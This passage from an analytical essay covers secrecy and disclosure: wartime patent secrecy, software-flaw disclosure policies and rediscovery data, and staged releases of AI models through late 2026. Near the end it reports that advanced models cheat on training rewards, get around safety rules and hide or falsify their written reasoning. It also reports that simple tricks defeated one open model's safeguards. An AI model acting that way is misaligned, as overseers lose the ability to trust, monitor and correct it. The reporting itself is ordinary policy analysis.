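- The effect was strongest among inventors more than 1,000 km away and undetectable within 100 km. Neighbors may hear about an invention in other ways, while distant inventors depend more on the published patent.

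### How far to trust these estimates

Case histories usually lack a good comparison. We cannot observe, for example, what Germany would have done if it had been able to read the Americans' graphite measurement. In the patent studies, thousands of broadly similar inventions stayed public, and secrecy for the others ended with the war, on a date that had little to do with any single invention. The checks on short orders and on inventions that officials reviewed but left public also show what the results look like when secrecy has little or no effect.

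Officials did not choose at random which inventions to make secret, and matching can correct only for differences that appear in the records, such as technical class and earlier citations. If officials tended to classify inventions from purely military lines of work, fewer civilian inventors would have built on them anyway, and the studies would overstate the harm from secrecy. The share of reviewed wartime applications that officials made secret also rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945. Gross argues that if officials had lowered their standards, the measured harm would be too small, because the later secret patents would have been less important.

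Citations are also a rough measure of use. In the wartime data, examiners added most of them, so a citation shows that two inventions were related but not that one inventor had read the other's patent. Patents did not have to list citations until 1947, so the data miss citations from the war years. Both studies found similar results using the wording of patents, which makes it less likely that the findings depend on citation habits. But neither study could detect a company using an idea without patenting anything.

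The modern study includes only secrecy orders that the government lifted, so it probably omits the most sensitive inventions, and its results may not apply to them.

### A cost without a benefit to set against it

Neither study measures the harm that secrecy prevented. That would require knowing what Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union could have done with the inventions, which patents do not record. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also excluded foreign citations, so they measured only a side effect of secrecy, how much it slowed inventors in the United States, and not how well it served its purpose of slowing foreign rivals.

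The orders may have been justified despite the 40% fall in citations. If one of the inventions would have helped an enemy sink ships, keeping it secret may have been worth the loss of some later patents. We also cannot multiply 40% by the number of orders to get a total loss for the country, because inventors who could not build on a secret patent may have worked on something else. Gross also found that the fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war.

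The officials who ran the wartime program had suspected some of these problems. At a meeting in August 1945, they worried that a permanent system would drive invention underground and slow technical progress. Industry groups raised similar objections in 2012, when the patent office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to inventions important to "economic security". The new orders would have guarded against a commercial danger rather than a military one, which would have been a weaker reason to accept the same harms.

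Research on ordinary patent publication also suggests that disclosure helps later inventors. A law that took effect in 2000 made the patent office publish most applications 18 months after filing. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018) estimate in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* that this shortened secrecy by about two years on average. De Rassenfosse and colleagues report that two studies of the change found substantially more information flowing from patents afterwards. They also cite Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, who found that local patenting rose after the government opened regional patent libraries between 1975 and 1997.

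Secrecy that a company chooses may have different effects. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite research by Ivan Png, who found that stronger legal protection for trade secrets increased companies' spending on research, and they warn against applying their results to voluntary secrecy. A company that withholds its own discovery can still sell products based on it and publish when it likes. Inventors under secrecy orders often could do neither, which may explain why so many small firms abandoned their fields. But both kinds of secrecy prevent other inventors from building on the withheld work.

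## Measurements: what follows the disclosure of software flaws

Researchers in software security have better evidence of what secrecy prevents than economists who study secrecy orders do. Many people search the same programs for flaws, software makers keep dated records of who reported what, and security companies often notice when attackers start using a flaw.

A software flaw, or vulnerability, can let an outsider take control of a computer. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that has no patch yet.

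### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

Many software companies used to prefer that nobody publish flaws. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, concede that hiding how a system works can slow an attacker down, but warn against making that the main protection. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote similarly in 1883 that an enemy should be able to steal a military code system without causing trouble. A company that expects its flaws to stay secret also has little reason to repair them.

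Frustration with slow repairs led some researchers to favor full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw immediately. This lets users protect themselves, perhaps by switching the program off, and puts pressure on the maker to act. But attackers also learn of the flaw before anyone has a patch.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, but without a deadline the maker can delay a fix indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles flaw reports at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, started with a 90-day deadline in 2014.

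Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the steps in a version that takes effect in January 2027:

1. A human researcher confirms the flaw and privately reports it to the maker, with a suggested patch if possible.
2. If the maker does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator.
3. The maker writes a patch. If it is making progress as the deadline approaches, it can ask for another 14 days.
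4. Anthropic announces the flaw when the patch comes out or the deadline passes, whichever happens first. The deadline is 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.
5. After a patch comes out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users can install it.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could plant false addresses in a DNS server and send its users to a fake bank or email site. The flaw was in the system's design, so many companies had to fix their products, and a patch from any one of them could have revealed the flaw to attackers while the other companies' products were still vulnerable.

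Sixteen experts met privately at Microsoft's headquarters on March 31 to agree on a fix. Microsoft, Cisco and other makers released their patches together on July 8. Kaminsky asked researchers not to speculate publicly about the details until he presented them at a conference in early August.

The flaw stayed secret for months while the makers wrote their patches, but for only 13 days after they released them. On July 21 Thomas Dullien, a German researcher whom Kaminsky had not briefed, published a largely correct guess. A security company that Kaminsky had briefed then posted a full explanation by mistake, and working exploits were public within days.

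The 13 days still helped. Among servers tested through Kaminsky's website, the vulnerable share fell from roughly 85% to about half by late July. People who run such a test are probably quicker than most to install a patch, so the improvement across all servers may have been smaller.

A patch partly discloses the flaw it fixes, because it shows experts where to look. The DNS patches revealed less than most, since their makers chose a general defense that did not point directly to the attack.

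### How makers and attackers respond

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a security website, to compare how quickly software makers patched flaws before and after the flaws became public. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public.

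The evidence that the threat of publication speeds up fixes is weaker than the evidence for publication itself. Project Zero reported that software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, and that only one flaw that year went past both the deadline and the grace period. But there was no comparison group without a deadline, and makers may have prioritized Project Zero's reports at the expense of others.

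In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras (2012) studied attackers using about four years of records from 11 million Windows computers that ran Symantec's security software. They took publicly known flaws and searched the older records for malicious files that had exploited them before disclosure. They found 18 of these "zero-day" flaws, 11 of which had not previously been identified as zero-days. Attackers had used the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

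Both sides of the debate can cite the study. Disclosure gave the flaws to many more attackers, but secrecy had left victims exposed to the original attackers for about ten months. Damage grew less than the number of attacks, because many later attacks must have hit computers that already had the patch. Bilge and Dumitras could not count zero-days that were still secret when they did the study.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

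The value of withholding a flaw depends largely on its rediscovery rate, which is r in the survival formula. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure it.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, uses data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private research group. The group had supplied exploits to governments, according to Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*. The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years. About a quarter became public within 18 months, while another quarter stayed hidden for more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days.

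In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how many of more than 2,600 mostly severe flaws had been reported to software makers by at least two separate parties. The rate was 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. Only two of 57 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a second finder. An earlier version of the paper gave higher figures for the browsers because it included duplicates from Google's testing software and repeat reports by the same person.

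| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | Kept secret by a private group | Reported to software makers |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider finds the flaw and it becomes public | A second party reports the flaw before it becomes public |
| Result | 5.7% in a year | 12.7% overall |

The results differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of flaws. The private group kept flaws that it could turn into working exploits, and presumably preferred those that others would miss. The flaws in the other study came from programs that many people were searching, often for rewards, and two people are more likely to find the same flaw if it is easy to find.

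The studies also counted different events. RAND's figure leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues could not observe rediscoveries after a flaw became public, when people have little reason to report it again. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Such bursts could happen when several people start using the same new tool or looking at the same part of a program. They do not fit the survival formula's assumption of a constant rate.

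RAND's figures also depend on how they are calculated. If flaws became public at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% became public in the first year, more than twice the study's 5.7%. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, whose company sells zero-days, put the average life at about one year.

Neither study measures how often a hostile intelligence agency finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that this is the question that most worries critics of government secrecy.

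### Flaws that governments keep

Intelligence agencies and police use zero-days to break into their targets' computers. In the United States, officials from several agencies decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it secret. They weigh its intelligence value against how many people use the software, how much damage an attack could do and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. Under rules that the White House published in November 2017, they reconsider each year the flaws they have kept secret, but agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers can limit what they disclose.

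The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. It did not say how many of those it had used before disclosing them. Trey Herr told CyberScoop that if others rediscovered flaws as often as his team had found, the government should keep fewer flaws or examine its choices more strictly.

#### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. According to the Washington Post, the agency used it for more than five years, and former officials described the intelligence it produced as extraordinary. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had NSA hacking tools. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

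On May 12, 59 days after the patch, attackers released WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June another program, NotPetya, spread using the same exploit and other methods, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

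As far as the public record shows, nobody else reported the flaw during those five years, so the NSA may have been right that outsiders were unlikely to find it. The secret got out because someone obtained the agency's tools, a risk that rediscovery rates do not measure. The leak also gave WannaCry's makers a working exploit. If they had rediscovered the flaw themselves, they would still have had to build one, a task that took RAND's private group a median of 22 days.

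Using an exploit can also reveal it. In 2019 Symantec reported that a hacking group widely linked to China had used versions of other NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools after observing an attack that used them.

*Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) treats WannaCry and NotPetya as reminders of the danger in leaving flaws unrepaired so that governments can use them. But the NSA's secrecy was only part of the problem, because most WannaCry victims had not installed a patch that was already available for their version of Windows. Microsoft offered users of some older versions a free patch only after the attack began. If the NSA had reported the flaw years earlier, far more computers would probably have been safe, although some hospitals would still have been running old or unpatched systems.

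### Attacks since AI began finding flaws

By 2026, AI models could find flaws much faster than people could repair them, as Project Glasswing showed. Several measures suggest that attackers have also become faster. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates from investigations by the security company Mandiant that the average time to exploit a flaw fell to minus seven days in 2025, which means that attackers typically started a week before a patch existed. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

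Two other companies, Rapid7 and VulnCheck, measure the time from a flaw's publication. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* gives Rapid7's figures on how soon flaws are added to the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses a broader list kept by VulnCheck. The 2024 figure below comes from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026).

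| Measure | Before | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to exploitation (Mandiant) | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| Median time from publication to the US government list (Rapid7) | 8.5 days | 5 days (2025) |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Share of exploited flaws used by the day of publication (VulnCheck) | 23.6% (2024), about 29% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |

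The figures differ so much because the companies measure time from different starting points and track different flaws. All the figures exclude flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which are the great majority.

The number of exploited flaws has grown much less than the number of known flaws. Garrity counted about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, nearly the same as in 2024 and 2025. Rapid7 (2026) found that newly published severe flaws doubled in a year, to 8,539 in the second quarter of 2026, while newly exploited flaws stayed at about 40. Garrity could attribute 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for all flaws.

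Garrity concludes that the danger from AI-assisted discovery has so far been "real but modest". Kutscher likewise did not consider AI the direct cause of breaches in 2025, so AI can't explain most of the acceleration up to then. But Garrity's data end in June 2026, before the strongest models of that autumn, and evidence of an attack often appears months after the flaw is published.

### The repair backlog

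The clearest change is in the number of flaws waiting for repair. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The security project Openwall (2026) recorded the totals for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November 2.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
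| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with patches doubled, but the number without patches tripled. Many more possible flaws have not been checked. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94% of those real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers. Maintainers also received 3,225 reports that the firms had not checked, which may include false alarms.

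Not every unpatched report is an urgent danger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for flaws rated by both Anthropic's model, Claude, and the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when its dashboard showed 421, so the totals may not be exact.

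Arora and colleagues' result may not apply well here, because a company can respond to publicity by moving engineers onto a repair, while a volunteer with hundreds of reports may have no one else to assign. In an article summarized in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), the cybersecurity expert Melissa Hathaway calls for governments and companies to coordinate patching on a large scale and invest in automated repair.

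### Shorter deadlines

In July 2025, Project Zero announced that it would tell the public within about a week of reporting a flaw that it had done so (Willis, 2025). It kept its existing timetable, which gives software makers 90 days to fix the flaw and users up to 30 more to install the patch.

In November 2026 the team decided that this was too slow. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that several people are more likely to find the same flaw because of AI, and that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero will therefore publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The limit is 90 days now, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Users no longer get a separate period to install patches before the details come out, so under the 90-day limit they have 80 days if the maker releases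 a patch on day 10 but only one day if it does so on day 89.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaced its own 90-day limit with the 30- and 45-day limits that start in January. Anthropic still withholds technical details for 30 days after a patch, whereas Silvanovich thinks such a delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic also sets a shorter deadline for serious flaws, while Project Zero treats all its findings alike on the grounds that severity does not change how likely attackers are to find them.

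The rediscovery rates from 2017 are no longer reliable. They came from human searchers and simple testing tools, so the rate is probably higher now for flaws that a widely available model can find. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws listed in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. Neither Anthropic nor Project Zero has published a new rate, so the size of any increase is unknown.

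Shorter deadlines are also risky while the backlog is so large. Software makers told Project Zero that an immediate change would expose flaws they had not yet repaired, and might lead them to fix the flaws it found before worse ones or to stop trying to meet the deadline. Because of these objections, the team is shortening the deadline in steps. Anthropic has already missed its own deadlines. More than 90 days after reporting some serious flaws, it had not published them, and in November it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

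Some repairs will take longer than 30 days however good the tools become, because they involve hardware, shared technical standards or equipment that is hard to update. Anthropic plans to negotiate a timetable for critical infrastructure and similar cases. Project Zero will continue to make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that became public in 2018.

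## Deployed systems: products that firms held back or released in stages, 2011 to 2026

A company that withholds a product cannot stop competitors from building the same thing. In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said that the company had built a tool that could identify a stranger from a phone photo, but had withheld it because people could use it in very bad ways. About a week later Facebook extended its face recognition to most countries, though only to suggest the names of users' friends in photos. In 2016 a Russian app, FindFace, let people identify strangers from their pictures on a social network. An American start-up, Clearview AI, later copied billions of photos from websites and sold a similar service to police. Google's decision may have kept such a tool from ordinary users for about five years, although the technology was also much less accurate in 2011.

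OpenAI's restraint with voice cloning achieved less. In March 2024 it announced Voice Engine, which could imitate a person from 15 seconds of recorded speech, and gave it only to a few partners who had to get the speaker's consent. But another company, ElevenLabs, had offered voice cloning to the public since January 2023. Two months before OpenAI's announcement, someone used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage Democrats in New Hampshire from voting in a primary. OpenAI also meant the announcement as a warning, and urged banks to stop identifying customers by voice. A year later it still had not released Voice Engine widely.

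### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. It published a paper on how the model worked but withheld the larger versions, the training text and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

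| Size of model (parameters) | Public release in 2019 |
|---|---|
| 124 million | February 14 |
| 355 million | Early May |
| 774 million | August 20 |
| 1.5 billion | November 5 |

From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions privately with outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of people in one group judged the model's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model further on writing from four extremist ideologies and found that it could then produce propaganda for each.

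In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI reported that people gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI therefore concluded that releasing the largest model would add little risk. Its detection program recognized about 95% of that model's output, a rate OpenAI considered too low for a website to rely on. It had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the versions already released.

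In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2. One student, Connor Leahy, had planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI, partly because he did not want to undermine an early attempt at caution. Then, two days after OpenAI released its third version of the model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published a full-sized replica that cost about $50,000 in computing. They argued that anyone who wanted to misuse such a model could build one the same way. As in the unilateralist's curse, a replica became public because the least worried group released it, even though several others had held back.

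OpenAI had therefore kept the full model to itself for about six months when the replica appeared, and it waited another 11 weeks to release its own model. Six months is a short time, but OpenAI had published the method and was relying mainly on the effort and expense of repeating it to deter others.

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. GPT-2 was largely a bigger version of an existing kind of model, and newspapers had described it as too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work hard to reproduce. OpenAI's defenders answered that the field needed practice with a fairly harmless model before it built a dangerous one.

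The experiment provided practice in staged release and showed that a company could pause between stages, get outsiders to study the model, and persuade some competitors to wait. But it did not show whether staged release prevents harm. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked, that the model was not much use to criminals, or that OpenAI could not see what they were doing with it. OpenAI also never had to decide what to do after a bad result, because it was still willing to continue after every study between the stages.

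### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger in 2026. In a test on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while its new model, Mythos Preview, produced 181 (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, unnoticed for 27 years, that let an attacker crash any machine running it.

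SecurityWeek notes that the model was already public knowledge when Project Glasswing launched on April 7, because Fortune had published a story about it less than two weeks earlier. Access to the model was much more tightly controlled. Amazon, which offered it through its cloud service, put selected organizations on a list and contacted them, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic promised Glasswing participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

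In about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 400 of these in its most important systems, along with 1,600 lesser bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

By May 22, open-source maintainers were known to have patched only 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

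A publicly available model provided some of the same benefit. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, those using it patched over 2,100 flaws with the public model Opus 4.7. Anthropic thinks patching went faster than in the open-source work largely because companies were repairing their own code. Mythos Preview could find subtler flaws, but the number of computers made safer probably depended more on how many engineers were available to fix the flaws.

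### The public version

On June 2 Anthropic announced that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, would join Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other AI developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release.

A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5, which only the Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers could use. When someone asks Fable 5 for help with certain cybersecurity, biology or chemistry tasks, it passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. It does the same if a user seems to be collecting answers in bulk to train a rival model.

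Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with the June 2 announcement. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic no longer required the safeguards to be as precise. On June 2 it had wanted safeguards that could block attackers while still helping defenders, but Fable 5 blocks much of the subject for everyone. Penn acknowledged that Fable 5 would also divert some harmless questions, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

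Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, the weaker model takes over in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also reports that testers found no single technique that defeats all the safeguards. Customers have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

This staged release differed from GPT-2's. At each stage in 2019, OpenAI gave everyone the same version, which was weaker than the one it was holding back. In 2026 Anthropic gave the public the strongest model for most purposes and limited its most dangerous uses to people it had approved. In October Anthropic replaced the single group of partners with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. The US government has also intervened, at one point ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models.

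### How much time the restriction bought

In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI by listing nine decisions that he said had cost the company money but made AI safer. One was waiting until June for the general release of models of this class, which Anthropic first had in February. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote (quoted in Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*).

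That is plausible, but not all four months were restraint, because developers normally test a model before releasing it. Anthropic could also keep training its next models while it waited. It mainly gave up sales when it might have had the best product on the market.

The public gained time until attackers could get a similar model without effective safeguards. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that such models "have now arrived". They were describing GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model could also build complete exploits on its own, and in their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

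Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while giving selected security partners access. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the company published the weights after the two weeks of tests.

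| Event in 2026 | Time since Glasswing began |
|---|---|
| April 7: defenders get Mythos Preview | – |
| June 9: the public gets Fable 5, with safeguards | 9 weeks |
| August 14: Z.ai's partners get GLM-5.3 | 18 weeks |
| About August 28: anyone can download GLM-5.3 | 20 weeks |

Defenders therefore had a head start of about 20 weeks over attackers who depended on downloadable models. This was slightly shorter than the 24 weeks of early access needed to offset the extra attacks from better models in the simulation by Landolt and colleagues. When the head start ended, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched.

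On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months. The first comparable open-weight model arrived in less than three months.

The 20-week figure could be too low, because GLM-5.3 did not match the best American models in every test. Irregular, a security research firm, gave it 13 simulated multi-step attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has an interest in describing open-weight models as dangerous, although US government testers at CAISI have also found Z.ai's models close behind American ones. They judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6,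 released in February.

Defenders' head start also depended on at least one company besides Anthropic holding back. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in ability in the same month as Mythos Preview. If OpenAI had published GPT-5.5's weights, Anthropic's restriction would have achieved very little. But OpenAI, whose program for defenders is called Daybreak, also requires organizations to register before they can use its models that are best at writing exploits.

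Future head starts may be shorter. AISI found that leading open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks through most of 2025, but only four to seven months behind by mid-2026. The gap between Glasswing and GLM-5.3 is within the newer range.

We don't yet know how much harm the delay prevented. VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws was steady up to June, but it ends two months before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

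### The case against Glasswing

In 2019, critics of OpenAI said that calling a model dangerous was good advertising, and people said the same of Mythos Preview. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that it is "a great way to build buzz" but thought the caution was justified. He looked up OpenBSD's records and found the fix for the 27-year-old flaw. Maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had also noticed that bug reports written with AI had recently gone from mostly worthless to often very good. Outsiders therefore had better evidence than they'd had for GPT-2, because maintainers can check whether a reported flaw is real.

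A second objection is that the model was less special than Anthropic suggested. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it, and that the security company Aisle claimed to beat it in several tests. If so, withholding the model protected people less. But Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits without an expert's help, and finding the same bugs by other means does not show that attackers already had that ability.

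The choice of partners also favored companies that were already powerful. The first group included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. A small software company had to wait for a model that its larger competitors were already using to secure their products. Anthropic justified its choice by the number of people who depend on the partners' software. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners added in June could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to start with large companies, but it doesn't help the users of smaller programs. Commey identified this problem with selecting only a few defenders. Anthropic's donations and the scanning of open-source projects only partly addressed it.

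The term "defenders" also did not fully fit the organizations with access. Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) includes the US government among the roughly 200 of them, and TechSpot reported that the NSA, which had kept the EternalBlue flaw secret for use in its own attacks, used the model.

Only nine weeks after describing the danger, Anthropic was selling Fable 5 for less than half the price of Mythos Preview, while it and OpenAI were racing to go public. Reuters noted that a wider release could help Anthropic keep its higher valuation. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to offer such models to everyone, so the release was not a change of plan. Better safeguards and commercial pressure may both have influenced the date. But Anthropic kept the most dangerous uses restricted after June, which it would have had less reason to do if the restrictions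 had been only for publicity.

Restrictions can also keep help from people who need it. When OpenAI's models were involved in a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, safeguards stopped the leading American models from helping to investigate. The company used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### The pause of November 2026

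By late 2026 some people inside Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that staged release could continue. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones and that many employees no longer believed the stronger models could be released safely.

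Besides misuse, their reasons included the difficulty of controlling the models. Developers train models by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety rules. Researchers had relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Vetting customers does not solve this problem, since an honest customer could still be using a model that nobody fully controls.

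Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. One proposal would let outsiders use the strongest models only through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics.

On November 30, six days after that article, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei made the announcement in an essay. Models already public stayed available.

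The same essay disclosed a stricter form of restraint, a delay in training. Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and to protect its weights from theft. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, or more than a third if the lead is only four months, the low end of AISI's range for cyber tasks.

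In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing AI development but against stopping it. He thinks a full halt is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also proposes laws that would apply to every company, including limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that AI will go well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

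Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's share price rose on news of the pause, although AI safety advocates were increasingly criticizing the company. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not regard the pause as a serious loss. That is encouraging for other companies that might consider pausing, though it also makes Anthropic's pause less convincing as a sacrifice.

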